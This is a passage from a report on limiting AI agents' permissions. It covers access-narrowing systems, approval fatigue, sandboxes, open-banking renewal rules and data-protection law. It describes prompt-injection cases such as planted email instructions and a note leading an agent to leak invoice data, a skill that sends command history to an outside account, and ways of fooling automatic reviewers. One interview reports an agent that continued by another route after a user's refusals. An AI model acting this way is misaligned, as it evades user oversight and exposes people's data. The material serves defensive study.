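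necessity = P(success with the tool) − P(success without it)

In one example, an agent with 47 tools had to find a failed software release in the logs and file a bug report. Its success rate fell from 93% to 5% without the tool for reading cloud files, and to 8% without the tool for creating reports. Removing the command line made no measurable difference, although the agent had used it in 31% of its runs. Without it, the agent read a copy of the logs with the cloud tool. A developer who relied on usage records would therefore have granted a powerful tool that the task didn't need.

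There are far too many combinations of tools to test them all, so PRISM runs 512 trials per benchmark and trains a model to predict the other results. PRISM then groups similar tasks into roles, about seven on average, and chooses a set of tools for each. A second model assigns each new request to a role. If that model's confidence is low, the agent gets only the tools that the two most likely roles share, and the user is asked about the rest. This happened in 6.8% of sessions.

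Across 325 tasks from three benchmarks, PRISM reduced the average grant from 45.7 tools to 9.9. Agents succeeded in 78.2% of tasks with the narrower grants and 79.4% with every tool. This 1.2-point difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.21), so the true reduction in success could be zero or somewhat more than 1.2 points.

PRISM also reduced what Luo and colleagues call the blast radius from 100% with full access to 15.9%. This is the share of high-risk tools that an attacker could reach by taking over the best-placed tool and following the paths from its output to other tools. The measure gives a bank transfer the same weight as a comment on a bug report, so the user could still lose their savings if one of the tools within reach can make payments.

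Luo and colleagues also tested PRISM on 486 attacks from AgentDojo. The agents carried out at least one high-risk action in 58.2% of cases with full access, 20.5% with Progent and 6.1% with PRISM. The 20.5% for Progent isn't comparable with the 1.0% that Shi and colleagues found, because Luo and colleagues wrote Progent's policy templates themselves, used a different mix of models, and counted high-risk actions instead of successful attacks.

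Most of PRISM's remaining failures were in tasks that required permission to change things, as the household's payment does. PRISM grants or withholds whole tools, so it would give the household's agent a payment tool that could pay anyone. A bank token or a Progent rule would still have to limit the payee and the amount. PRISM's predictions also missed about 7.5% of the tools that tasks needed. Its results were weakest on ToolEmu, the benchmark with the most tools, where 71.3% of tasks succeeded and the blast radius was 23.6%. Narrowing access may also be harder in real systems than in simulations, since real tools return more varied results.

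*SkillScope* applies a similar test to agents' add-on skills. It runs a skill on many sample requests with a suspicious action removed, and flags the action if the task still succeeds or if the request never authorised it. One skill it examined displays a graph of the user's working sessions, but also collects the computer's command history and network settings to send to an outside account. On 200 labelled skills, the system's F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 94.53%. The system then rewrites skills so that flagged actions run only when the request calls for them. This reduced unneeded or unauthorised actions by 88.56%, and the agent still completed every legitimate task in the test.

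The table compares the four systems that have the most complete results for whole tasks.

| System | Test | Attacks or exposure | Tasks completed, full access → narrowed | Needed permissions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conseca | 20 office tasks | blocked one planted request wherever it was inappropriate | 14.0 → 12.0 of 20 | no separate count |
| Progent | AgentDojo and ASB | successful attacks 39.9% → 1.0% and 70.3% → 3.9% | about the same | no separate count |
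| Noyan's classifier | 100 written requests | weighted exposure down 84.4%; no attacks run | no tasks run | 23% of tasks lost at least one |
| PRISM | 325 tasks from three benchmarks | high-risk actions under attack 58.2% → 6.1% | 79.4% → 78.2% | model overlooked about 7.5% of needed tools |

### Can anyone do this for real tasks?

A fair objection is that these benchmarks use tasks somebody has already defined, whereas real requests are often vague and change as the work proceeds. Kanchi makes a version of this objection, arguing that assignments change hourly while permissions change slowly. Surapani and colleagues add that it may be unclear which permissions a task includes, and that a manipulated prompt can widen them.

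Noyan replies that companies settled for broad roles because nobody could work out permissions for every small thing an employee did. An agent's tasks, however, arrive as text that software can read before granting access. In *PAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues propose that submitting a task should itself authorise only the operations the task implies. This works well for "pay $120 to the electricity company" but is harder for "pay this month's electricity bill", because the amount is in an email that the agent hasn't read yet.

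The disagreement is mostly about requests of that second kind. Tsai and Bagdasarian use the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the tasks in their manager's email. Conseca can't predict what the agent will need, because its policy model never sees the email. Progent's model can see it, but a planted instruction may arrive the same way as the manager's real one. A more accurate model would confuse the two less often, but it would still be granting more access based on text that an attacker could have written. Someone has to approve the extra access, or the user has to set a limit beforehand and accept that some legitimate work will fall outside it.

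The request itself can also be compromised. A user might paste text from a false bill into it, or another agent might write it after reading a planted instruction. Noyan acknowledges that the classifier would grant too much if given a poisoned description. Conseca ignores email contents, but that wouldn't help here because it trusts whatever the user types.

For routine work in a known setting, the sceptics' position looks too strong. PRISM and Progent greatly reduced successful attacks or dangerous actions with little measured harm to the work. The evidence is much weaker for open-ended requests. The two kinds of error also have different consequences, because an agent that lacks a permission can usually stop and ask for it, while one with an unnecessary permission to make payments may use it before anyone notices. Where a loss would be irreversible, it therefore makes sense to grant too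 little and accept some extra questions.

Even when a list of permissions is accurate, the actions it permits can cause harm in combination. Tsai and Bagdasarian point out that an agent can flood somebody's inbox by sending emails that are each harmless, and Conseca checks each action separately. Noyan tried forbidding dangerous pairs of permissions. One rule removed internet requests from any agent that could also read uploaded files. The rules changed nothing when the classifier was working, because it never granted a forbidden pair. Without the classifier, they blocked 28 of the data department's 90 tasks, none of which needed both permissions. Noyan suggests blocking the second permission only when the agent tries to use it after the first, but has not tested this.

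*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) examines how permissions held by different agents in a company can combine. For example, one agent might read customer records and save notes to a shared folder, while another emails the folder's contents to suppliers. Each agent could pass a check of its own permissions, even though together they send customer data outside the company.

An action can also stop being appropriate while the agent still has permission for it. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) observes that each of an agent's actions may be allowed even when it is based on outdated information. If the electricity company cancelled the bill after the user approved the payment, the bank would still accept the agent's $120 payment, because the payee, amount and time would all match the token.

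## What does narrow access cost the people who use agents?

To give the agent Grant B for this month's electricity bill, someone in the household has to open the bank's approval screen and check the payee and amount. This is little trouble once a month, but an agent that also handles email, the calendar and shopping might need approval twenty times a day. The household could then lose much of the time it hoped to save.

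### Interruptions, failures, set-up, delay and lost features

Users notice interruptions first. Each permission request takes a few seconds to answer and makes the user lose their place in their work. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners about their coding agents and then surveyed 115. One interviewee said that using an agent to save time makes little sense if "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

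Some tasks fail because the agent lacks a permission. This happened rarely in PRISM's benchmarks, but people also refuse actions they need. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant for a day of email, travel and spending. The assistant attempted 18 actions, 11 of which were required for the tasks. Participants who had to approve or refuse each action refused about 6% of the required ones.

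Narrowing an agent's access takes set-up work before the agent can do anything useful, and the work recurs. Coding agents are commonly restricted with a sandbox, an enclosed environment that lets the agent reach only certain folders and websites. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the company's own sandbox as high-maintenance because someone has to configure each new capability.

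When an agent stops to ask for approval, the delay can be a bigger problem than the interruption. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* acknowledges that under the product's default prompts, a user can't start a large task and walk away. If an agent asks a question at 10 p.m. and the user sees it at 7 a.m., the work waits nine hours for an answer that takes ten seconds. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, a customer describes an agent that worked without approvals from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and had three proposed code changes ready in the morning. Companies choose satisfied customers for such accounts, but an agent that had to wait for approval overnight couldn't have done the same.

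Some features don't work if access ends with each task. An agent that forgets everything between sessions can't learn that the household always pays the gas bill from the joint account, so the user has to explain it again.

### Work that needs standing access

An agent that watches an inbox has to read messages as they arrive, at unpredictable times. To approve access each time, the user would have to watch the inbox too. An agent that monitors a production system has the same problem, since a server may fail at 3 a.m. and the agent needs to see the logs immediately.

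These jobs need lasting access, but not to everything. Watching an inbox requires permission to read new mail, not to send or delete messages. The monitoring agent needs to read the logs and perhaps restart one service. When it finds a problem that requires more access, it can wake an engineer or request a short-lived grant. Standing read access still puts private data at risk, as Drift's customers found, and that risk can't be removed without giving up the feature.

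### What phones showed

Smartphone makers faced the problem of approval screens long before developers of AI agents did. Android used to list an app's permissions before installation, and the user could accept them or cancel. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) reported on a survey of 308 users and a laboratory study of 25. In each, 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions when installing an app. Only 3% of the survey respondents could answer all three questions about what the permissions meant.

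People did care about the access itself. In *Android Permissions Remystified*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015) tracked 36 people's phones and later asked the participants about particular requests for data. About 80% wanted to stop at least one request, and participants considered more than a third of the requests invasive. But apps on these phones requested sensitive data, mostly location, around eight times a minute, so prompting for every request would have made the phones unusable.

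### How carefully people approve agents' requests

Coding agents have brought back frequent permission prompts. Anthropic's engineers reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accepted 93% of these prompts. By August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the requests, because most requests are harmless. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can send approval requests to a second model instead of the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample in which the second model reviewed 720 requests and refused 7. A perfectly attentive person might also have approved about 99% of them.

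Better evidence comes from a coding study in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They caught about 17% of such commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had none of their own files at risk, so they may have been more careless than usual, and Anthropic published the comparison to explain why it was making the automatic check the default. But the 75-point gap is too large for those two things alone to explain.

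Yan's participants did considerably better. Those who were asked to approve each action blocked 59.6% of the seven that went beyond the day's tasks. They had only 18 decisions to make, each described in plain language, and spent about eight seconds on each. They may have allowed some of the seven deliberately. Nearly nine in ten let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but many travellers would welcome.

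A permission prompt also may not show what makes a request harmful. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes a request to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but authorises whatever code the file contains. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) study requests that look harmless because the evidence of harm is several steps earlier. In their example, a user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals from some invoices. A planted note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor, and neither the recipient nor the file name shows that anything is wrong.

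Hossain and colleagues tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions.

| Prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with the overall consequence stated | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

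Better information more than halved the unsafe approvals, but it doubled the time per decision and led people to refuse legitimate requests more often. The study was too small to establish that stating the consequence works better than simply showing the log.

### How more prompts can mean less protection

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that comes from answering many similar requests. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 47.7% of respondents said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. These figures are self-reported, so the true ones are probably worse.

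A prompt to approve a harmless action prevents no harm, and it leaves the user with less attention for the next dangerous one. If the rates from Anthropic's test held elsewhere, users would be less than a third as likely to catch a dangerous command after 50 harmless prompts as they would be near the start.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, turns this into a model. A reviewer who has already handled ℓ requests catches a dangerous one with probability

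r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where C is the number of requests the reviewer can handle before tiring. With C = 25, the reviewer catches everything up to that point, half of the dangerous requests after 50, and a fifth after 65. Turan applied the model to 125 deliberately difficult coding actions. Sending all of them to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through, while sending 64% of them let 42% through. An attacker could exploit the same weakness by burying one malicious request among dozens of dull ones.

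Turan calculated the numbers from the assumed formula and didn't test them on people. The assumption that a fresh reviewer catches everything looks far too generous compared with the 17% in Anthropic's experiment. The assumed decline with repetition has better support.

Prompts can also reduce protection by driving people to switch them off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks disabled, according to Anthropic, and nearly half of active command-line users have written a rule that lets some commands skip the prompt. Many of these rules cover almost any command. Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit among OpenAI staff. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and in 80 the user had chosen to approve everything automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts a session.

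### Twenty approvals a day

Suppose a user answers 20 approval requests a day at ten seconds each. That takes about 20.3 hours a year. If the user values an hour at $20, the approvals cost about $406 a year.

They are worth that if they prevent more than $406 of losses. The number of incidents a year at which they break even is

yearly cost ÷ (loss per incident × share of incidents the user catches)

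The table assumes that the user catches half, which is between the results of Yan's study and Anthropic's. A calendar mistake costs $50, perhaps for a missed appointment. With the full bank login, a thief can take the household's $30,000 savings, or a badly mistaken agent can lose them.

| What the user approves | Time a year | Cost a year | Loss per incident | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
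| every calendar action | 20.3 hours | $406 | $50 | 16 incidents a year |
| every bank action, full login | 20.3 hours | $406 | $30,000 | one in 37 years |
| every bank action, $120 limit | 20.3 hours | $406 | $120 | 7 incidents a year |
| 72 payments a year, full login | 40 minutes | $13 | $30,000 | one in about 1,100 years |

Approving every action is a waste of time for the calendar unless the agent is very bad. If the user catches half of incidents, it is worthwhile for the full bank login even when a disaster would happen only once in a few decades. If the user catches only 13.6%, the break-even rate for the full login rises to one disaster in ten years, and many users would reasonably doubt that their risk is that high.

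The last two rows matter more for design. A limit that the bank enforces makes most of the approvals unnecessary, because the possible loss is small. Asking only about payments allows 33 seconds for each one, about as long as people took with Hossain and colleagues' most informative prompt, and still takes less than an hour a year. That row applies only if the bank stops any payment the user hasn't approved and the agent can't cause a large loss in another way, such as by changing the address on the account.

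### The case for broad access

Ten seconds is an average for people who find a screen easy to use. Someone who uses a screen reader or controls a computer with a single switch might need a minute for each approval, so twenty a day would take 122 hours a year. These users may also gain the most from an agent, because filling in forms themselves takes them longer too. Their alternative is sometimes to give a relative or carer their bank card, which is broad access with no technical limits. This argument is serious, but the approval studies tested programmers, paid testers and online volunteers, so they don't measure how large the benefit is.

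Small firms face a similar imbalance in set-up work. Anthropic reports that Garner Health used central settings to switch all 550 of its employees to automatic review. A firm of five has to make many of the same decisions for about a hundredth as many people, usually without anyone who knows what the settings mean.

Refusing broad access can also backfire. If a bank's narrow route is tiresome or doesn't exist, users can still type their password into the agent, which gives it Grant A with none of OAuth's protections. Programmers do much the same when they turn off every check to escape prompts. Customers may also give up, as some did when open banking services repeatedly made them renew their consent. A narrow grant should therefore be compared with whatever users will do if they find it too much trouble.

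Most of this is an argument for interrupting the user less often, which doesn't always require giving the agent more authority. A disabled user who wants the bills paid without touching a screen needs an agent that can pay known companies without asking each time, and permission with a spending limit allows that. The argument for broad access is strongest for open-ended work, where nobody can list the payees or files beforehand.

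### Asking less often

The best evidence is for boundaries set in advance. Anthropic's sandbox confines Claude Code to chosen folders and approved internet addresses and lets it work freely inside them. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that this cut permission prompts by 84% in internal use. Both limits are needed, because an agent with unrestricted internet access could send files out, and one with unrestricted file access could escape the sandbox. In Trębacz and colleagues' illustration, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside Codex's sandbox and needed no review. Here narrower access reduced interruptions, because the user didn't have to supervise access the agent didn't have.

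A sandbox also applies the same limits to every method an agent tries, while permission prompts can leave a user unsure whether a refusal still holds. After one of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several of an agent's requests, the agent stopped asking and continued by another method. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new method went against those refusals.

For email and banking, the equivalent would be ready-made bundles, such as "read bills and pay saved companies up to $150 a month". Letting users write broad rules from scratch has worked less well. Yan had some participants choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, including spending and deletion. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. Prompts fell from 18 to 10.9 on average, but these participants blocked about 20 percentage points less of the unwanted activity than those who were asked about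 every action, and they didn't reliably save time once the time spent setting rules was counted. A bundle written by the platform could be more specific, though Yan didn't test one.

An automatic reviewer can take over many of the remaining decisions. Of the 720 Codex requests that left the sandbox, three reached the user. But the reviewer doesn't narrow the agent's access, and it makes mistakes. Anthropic's version blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a test in March 2026 but let through 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what Claude's user wanted. It often identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Trębacz and colleagues say that testers misled their reviewer into approving commands, and they don't expect such systems to offer guarantees. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

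When an action is reversible, the option to undo it can replace the permission prompt. Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, and Railway similarly delays deletions by 48 hours. Undo helps only if somebody notices the mistake in time, and *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people who checked an agent's step-by-step record missed small but important errors. Undo also can't take back a medical record once it has been disclosed.

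People seem to accept prompts for high-impact actions when the prompts are well timed. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 81% of 48 participants preferred confirmations at well-chosen points during a task to a single one at the end, and 77% disagreed that the extra checks disrupted them. The checks also shortened the tasks, especially when the agent had gone wrong early.

For the household, the bank could let the agent pay saved companies within a monthly cap and ask the user for approval only when the agent tries to add a payee. If the agent does this once a month and the user spends 33 seconds on each request, the approvals take less than seven minutes a year.

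## What did open banking show about time-limited access?

Open banking lets another company's software read a customer's bank data, or make payments from the account, with the customer's permission. It is the closest precedent for the household's agent because regulators have decided how much of an account such software may reach and how long it may keep that access. Most of the software has been ordinary apps for budgeting, lending and bookkeeping, which do only what they are programmed to do. But customers in Europe have been answering these apps' requests to renew access since 2019, so there is some evidence of how people respond when access expires.

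### Screen scraping

Open banking began with shared passwords. A customer gave an app their online banking login, and the app signed in as the customer and copied the data from the screen. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2024), the US regulator for household finance, called this method, known as screen scraping, "a still common but risky practice". An app that needed only last month's income held a login that could also be used to empty the account, as with Grant A in the household example.

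The method spread because apps could use it without the bank's cooperation. The CFPB's *Required Rulemaking on Personal Financial Data Rights* (2024) estimates that by 2022 at least 100 million US consumers had given another company access to their accounts, and that software accessed or tried to access those accounts 50 to 100 billion times that year. For 100 million customers, that averages between one and three times a day each. Customers could not have approved each visit, so any workable rule had to let access continue for a while without the customer present.

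### The European 90-day rule

The EU's second Payment Services Directive, of 2015, and the technical standards in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) offered an alternative to the shared password. Under these rules, an account information service reads data and a payment initiation service makes payments. A firm with permission only to read data may not make payments. Banks must give approved firms access through either a dedicated interface for software or an adapted version of the customer's online banking. The firm identifies itself when it connects, so the bank knows that an app is connecting and which one it is.

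To make a payment, the customer normally has to pass strong customer authentication, which means proving their identity in two independent ways, such as a password and a code on a phone. The approval covers one amount and one payee, and changing either invalidates it. European law has therefore required something close to Grant B for most online payments since 2019.

Read access to account data was less restricted. Once the customer had passed the two checks, the app could repeatedly retrieve the balance and the last 90 days of transactions. After 90 days, the app lost its access unless the customer authenticated at the bank again.

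The 90 days were a maximum, and apps had no right to the full period. The European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafted the standards, explains in its *Final Report on the amendment of the RTS on SCA&CSC* (2022) that they allow banks to skip authentication when a customer looks at account information. A bank that didn't want to use this exemption could ask customers to authenticate more often.

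### Customers lost at renewal

A customer had to renew access separately for every combination of app and bank, using two security credentials each time. Someone with three apps, each connected to two banks, would have had six connections and about 24 renewals a year.

Many people didn't re-authenticate when the 90 days ran out. According to Finextra's *FCA boosts Open Banking by removing 3-month re-authentication requirement*, one trade association told the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, that apps were losing around 20% to 40% of their customers at that point. Other firms also complained of high drop-out rates and called the requirement "onerous", according to the FCA's summary of industry feedback, quoted by Duncan (2021) in *FCA 90-day rule change 'huge win' for Open Banking industry*.

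The 20% to 40% figure helped to change the law, but the evidence for it is weak. It comes from a single association, whose members wanted the rule removed. It also counts both customers who still wanted the app but gave up on the login and customers who had stopped using the app months earlier. The rule failed the first group, but it was meant to end the app's access to the second group's accounts. The figure is therefore better read as an upper limit on the harm done by inconvenience.

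Even so, the table is useful for seeing the tradeoffs in choosing the length of a time limit. Its figures are based on the assumptions that the same share of customers drops out at each renewal and that people abandon apps at random times.

| Renewal every | Customers left after a year, 20% lost each time | Customers left after a year, 40% lost each time | Average time an abandoned app keeps its access |
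|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 41% | 13% | 45 days |
| 180 days | 64% | 36% | 90 days |
| one year | 80% | 60% | about 183 days |

The real losses at later renewals were probably smaller, because the customers who remained were keener. A longer gap might also lose more people at each renewal, since more would have lost interest by then. Even so, each extension of the gap should keep more customers overall and leave forgotten access open for longer. The last column has had much less attention than the others. Nobody seems to have published a figure for the misuse that renewal prevented, so regulators were weighing a measured loss of customers against an assumed reduction in misuse.

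### The UK and EU changes

The UK kept the European standards when it left the EU, but on 29 November 2021 the FCA replaced the 90-day login at the bank with a requirement that customers reconfirm their consent with the app. The change was reported in *FCA publishes changes to 90-day reauthentication rules* (2021) by the Open Banking Implementation Entity (OBIE), which ran the UK's shared standards. Apps had to start asking for reconfirmation by 26 March 2022. Customers could now simply choose "yes" or "no" every 90 days, according to Finextra's *FCA's amendment to the 90 day PSD2 rule comes into effect*.

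The interval stayed the same, but the app is now supposed to stop by itself if the customer does nothing, whereas under the old rule the bank shut it out. Bird & Bird's *The FCA sets out final rule changes to its strong customer authentication* points out that the app doesn't have to tell the bank whether the customer reconfirmed. A bank may still demand a fresh login if it has objective grounds, such as suspected fraud. The change was optional for banks at first, though Hogan Lovells' *SCA-RTS* notes that the FCA strongly encouraged them to adopt it and left open the possibility of making it compulsory.

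The EU kept renewal at the bank and made it less frequent. *SCA amendments to apply from 25 July 2023* (Financial Institutions News, 2022) describes an amendment that extended the interval from 90 to 180 days. Under certain conditions, the amendment also barred banks from requiring authentication more often when a customer reads account data through an app.

*Response to public hearing on the Consultation paper on the amendment*, a submission to the EBA, argued that access would still end abruptly after a longer interval. It also objected that customers give consent to the app but have to renew it at the bank, which makes the bank responsible for reminding its competitors' customers. This is a fair complaint about competition, but having the bank enforce the limit is better for security because the limit still works when the app is careless, compromised or dishonest.

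The EU is moving towards the British arrangement. Under the Payment Services Regulation that the European Commission proposed in June 2023, the bank would authenticate customers only when an app first connects, and the app would then have to authenticate them every 180 days. Banks would also have to provide a dashboard where customers can see which firms have access and withdraw it. The European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on the reform in November 2025, but it has a long transition period, so the existing 180-day rule from 2023 still applies.

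Access more commonly outlives its purpose because the customer has forgotten that the app exists. An expiry date works in that case, while a dashboard helps only customers who remember to look at it.

### The American rule

Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave US consumers a right to their own financial data, and the CFPB finished the implementing rule in October 2024. The EU's 2015 directive had already barred account information services from using data for anything except the service the customer explicitly requested. The American rule sets out a similar limit in more detail.

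Under the CFPB's *§ 1033.421 Third party obligations*, an app may collect, use and keep only the data that is "reasonably necessary to provide the consumer's requested product or service". The limit on collection covers which data the app collects, how often and for how long. Targeted advertising, cross-selling and the sale of data can't count as part of another product. Collection must also end after one year unless the customer signs a new authorisation.

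The two limits apply together, so a year is the maximum. A lender that checks a customer's income for one loan probably needs only a few days of access, and the rule gives it no right to keep that access for the rest of the year. For agents, this may be the most useful provision in open banking, because it ties the length of access to the task and adds a fixed end date that still applies if someone interprets the task too broadly.

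The rule also covers two problems that credentials alone handle badly. First, cancelling a token can't stop an app from using or keeping data it already has. The rule requires the app to stop doing both when a customer withdraws permission or doesn't renew it, unless the requested service still needs the data. Second, before an app passes data to another company, it must bind that company by contract to most of the same duties. OAuth's token exchange lets whoever runs the server decide whether to narrow access as it passes from one service to the next, whereas this rule makes narrowing a legal obligation.

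Parts of the rule are looser. Apps may use the data to improve the product the customer asked for, and an agent provider could try to read that as permission to train its model on customers' transactions. The rule also doesn't prohibit screen scraping, as Sidley's *CFPB Releases Final Rule on Personal Financial Data Rights* notes, but a bank can't meet its obligations by allowing it.

| | EU, 2019 to 2023 | EU since July 2023 | UK since March 2022 | US rule of 2024 |
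|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest time between renewals | 90 days | 180 days | 90 days | one year |
| Where the customer renews | at the bank | at the bank | in the app | with the app |
| What renewal takes | two security credentials | two security credentials | a yes or no | a new signed authorisation |
| Who must end access without renewal | the bank | the bank | the app | the app |

No regulator can currently enforce the rule in the last column. Banks and their trade associations sued as soon as the CFPB finished the rule, and on 29 October 2025 a federal court in Kentucky barred the agency from enforcing it until it completes a new rule. The court thought the challengers would probably show that the rule was arbitrary and exceeded the CFPB's powers, according to the National Law Review's *Federal Court Halts Implementation of CFPB's Open Banking Rule* (2025).

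By then the CFPB had turned against its own rule. Its notice *Personal Financial Data Rights Reconsideration* (2025) reopened the questions of who may act as a consumer's representative, whether banks may charge for access, and how to handle security and privacy. An appeals court paused the litigation on 30 March 2026 to wait for a replacement rule, as Orrick's *Sixth Circuit pauses appeals challenging CFPB's open banking rule pending rulemaking* (2026) reports. The CFPB sent a proposal to the White House for review in August but did not make it public. The proposal was still under review in October, according to Bloom Credit's *Where Section 1033 Actually Stands* (2026), a guide from a company that sells data-sharing software to banks. The 2024 text remains in the federal code with its deadlines suspended.

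The one-year maximum isn't one of the four questions, though the review of privacy could affect it. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026) expects the duties on apps to survive in some form. The question about representatives matters more for agents. If the new rule recognises only representatives with a legal duty to put the customer's interests first, an AI company would have to accept that duty or go without the right of access.

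New York may act sooner. Two matching bills introduced in March 2026 would create a similar right under state law, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Both were still in committee in October.

### What carries over to agents

Open banking separates reading an account from paying out of it, and agents need almost the same separation. A household in Europe can let an app watch its account for months while still approving each payment, and this would suit an agent that watches for bills. The UK has gone further with variable recurring payments, which its largest banks have had to offer since 2022 for moving money between a customer's own accounts. The customer approves an arrangement once, with a maximum for each payment and for each period, and the bank refuses anything above it. Extending this to electricity companies would provide the monthly cap that makes most approvals unnecessary.

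Open banking's limits on breadth are harder to copy than its time limits. Bank data comes in a few standard types, so a regulator can specify "the balance and 90 days of transactions" and every bank will know what to release. But an inbox has no field that marks an email as a bill, which is partly why Gmail's scopes are coarse.

The American test of purpose has a related problem. It works when a brief description of the service, which the rule requires apps to give customers, makes clear what data the app needs. "Shows your spending by category" does this. But an agent provider could truthfully write "helps with whatever you ask", and nearly all the data in the account would then be reasonably necessary. The rule would still forbid selling the data, but it would hardly narrow what the agent could see. The word "job" in Saltzer and Schroeder's principle raises the same problem, which open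 banking avoided only because the jobs were small and familiar. For agents, the test would have to apply to each task instead of to the product.

Open banking's time limits carry over least well to agents. A limit of 90 days or a year ends access that people have forgotten they granted, which is a reasonable concern for reading a bank balance. An agent can do damage in a single session, as Summer Yue's and Jason Lemkin's did. A 90-day limit is worth having for an agent's standing permission to read, but it is far too long for permission to pay or delete.

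Renewal is also a weak form of supervision. Customers confirm that they still want the service without learning what the software did in the past three months. The UK's change made renewal so easy that some people presumably confirm without thinking, much as they approve a coding agent's requests. This matters little for an app with fixed behaviour, but an agent's behaviour can get worse between renewals, so its renewal screen should at least list what it has read, paid and changed.

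### What made the limits enforceable

European regulators could enforce these limits for three reasons. Apps came from firms with a licence or registration that a regulator could take away. They connected through an interface where the bank could recognise them and refuse anything outside their permission. And each country had a named authority that could change the rules when they failed. The FCA changed the rules for banks as well as apps. Some UK banks had offered apps only the adapted version of online banking, which caused problems, so the FCA required dedicated interfaces for personal and small-business current accounts. *PS21/19* gave banks 18 months to build them.

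The American version didn't require apps to have a licence. A firm had to certify to the customer that it would follow the rule, and the CFPB defined processing financial data as a financial service so that its general ban on unfair and deceptive practices would apply. Almost everything therefore depended on the CFPB, and the duties became unenforceable when a court blocked the agency and its new leadership changed course. The 100 million Americans who had already connected their accounts kept their apps on whatever terms the apps, aggregators and banks had agreed among themselves.

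Most agents operate with even less regulation and standardization. A company needs no licence to offer an agent that reads email, interfaces differ between platforms, and no single authority covers email, banking and health care. An agent can also bypass the bank's software interface by signing in to its ordinary website with the customer's password. This is a form of screen scraping in which the software can now choose what to click.

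## What does existing law already require?

Anyone may offer an agent without a licence, but a company that uses one on its customers' data already has legal duties to limit the agent's access. Some of these duties include the words "least privilege". The duties mostly apply to organisations that hold other people's data. For example, a hospital that connects an agent to patients' records must consider how much the agent needs to see, but a patient who connects one to their own records usually has no such duty.

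### Data protection in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, and the UK kept its own version when it left the EU. Most duties fall on the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. Under Article 5(1)(c), personal data must be "limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. Article 32 requires security that suits the risk.

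Article 25 of the GDPR comes closest to least privilege. Its second paragraph, reproduced in VeraSafe's *Article 25 EU GDPR Data protection by design and by default*, requires controllers to process by default only the data "necessary for each specific purpose". The requirement covers how much data they collect, how long they keep it, and its "accessibility". A company that lets an agent search its entire customer database to answer one complaint has arguably breached that paragraph, even if the agent opens only one record.

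The article gives companies some leeway. Its first paragraph lets a controller consider the state of the art and the cost when building in safeguards (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016). The second paragraph doesn't mention these factors, but it requires only "appropriate" measures. *Data Protection by Design and by Default*, a legal study, accordingly describes the whole article as a "qualified duty". If a platform offers only a full-mailbox scope, a company could plead that nothing narrower was available, though that defence may fail once the platform adds a narrower scope.

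Regulators have enforced these articles against excessive access. In 2018 Portugal's data protection authority fined a hospital €400,000 after finding that it had 296 doctors but 985 active accounts with a doctor's access to patient records.

In *Managing agents in the age of agentic AI*, Webber applies the same articles to agents. She asks whether a purchasing agent needs a supplier's entire litigation files or only a risk score, and she advises companies to revoke access as soon as the purpose is fulfilled. This would amount to task-bound access only if the purpose were as narrow as a task, because the GDPR ties access to a purpose, which can last much longer. A company whose purpose is "answering customers' questions" could justify an agent's access for years.

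### What regulators told companies about agents in 2026

The most detailed advice is in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), a 71-page guide from Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD. In one example, someone needs to check whether an employee is on an event's guest list. Downloading the list would reveal every other guest, but asking the organiser about that one person would not. The AEPD notes that the choice is the same whether a human or an agent does the job, so data minimisation depends on how the company designs the work.

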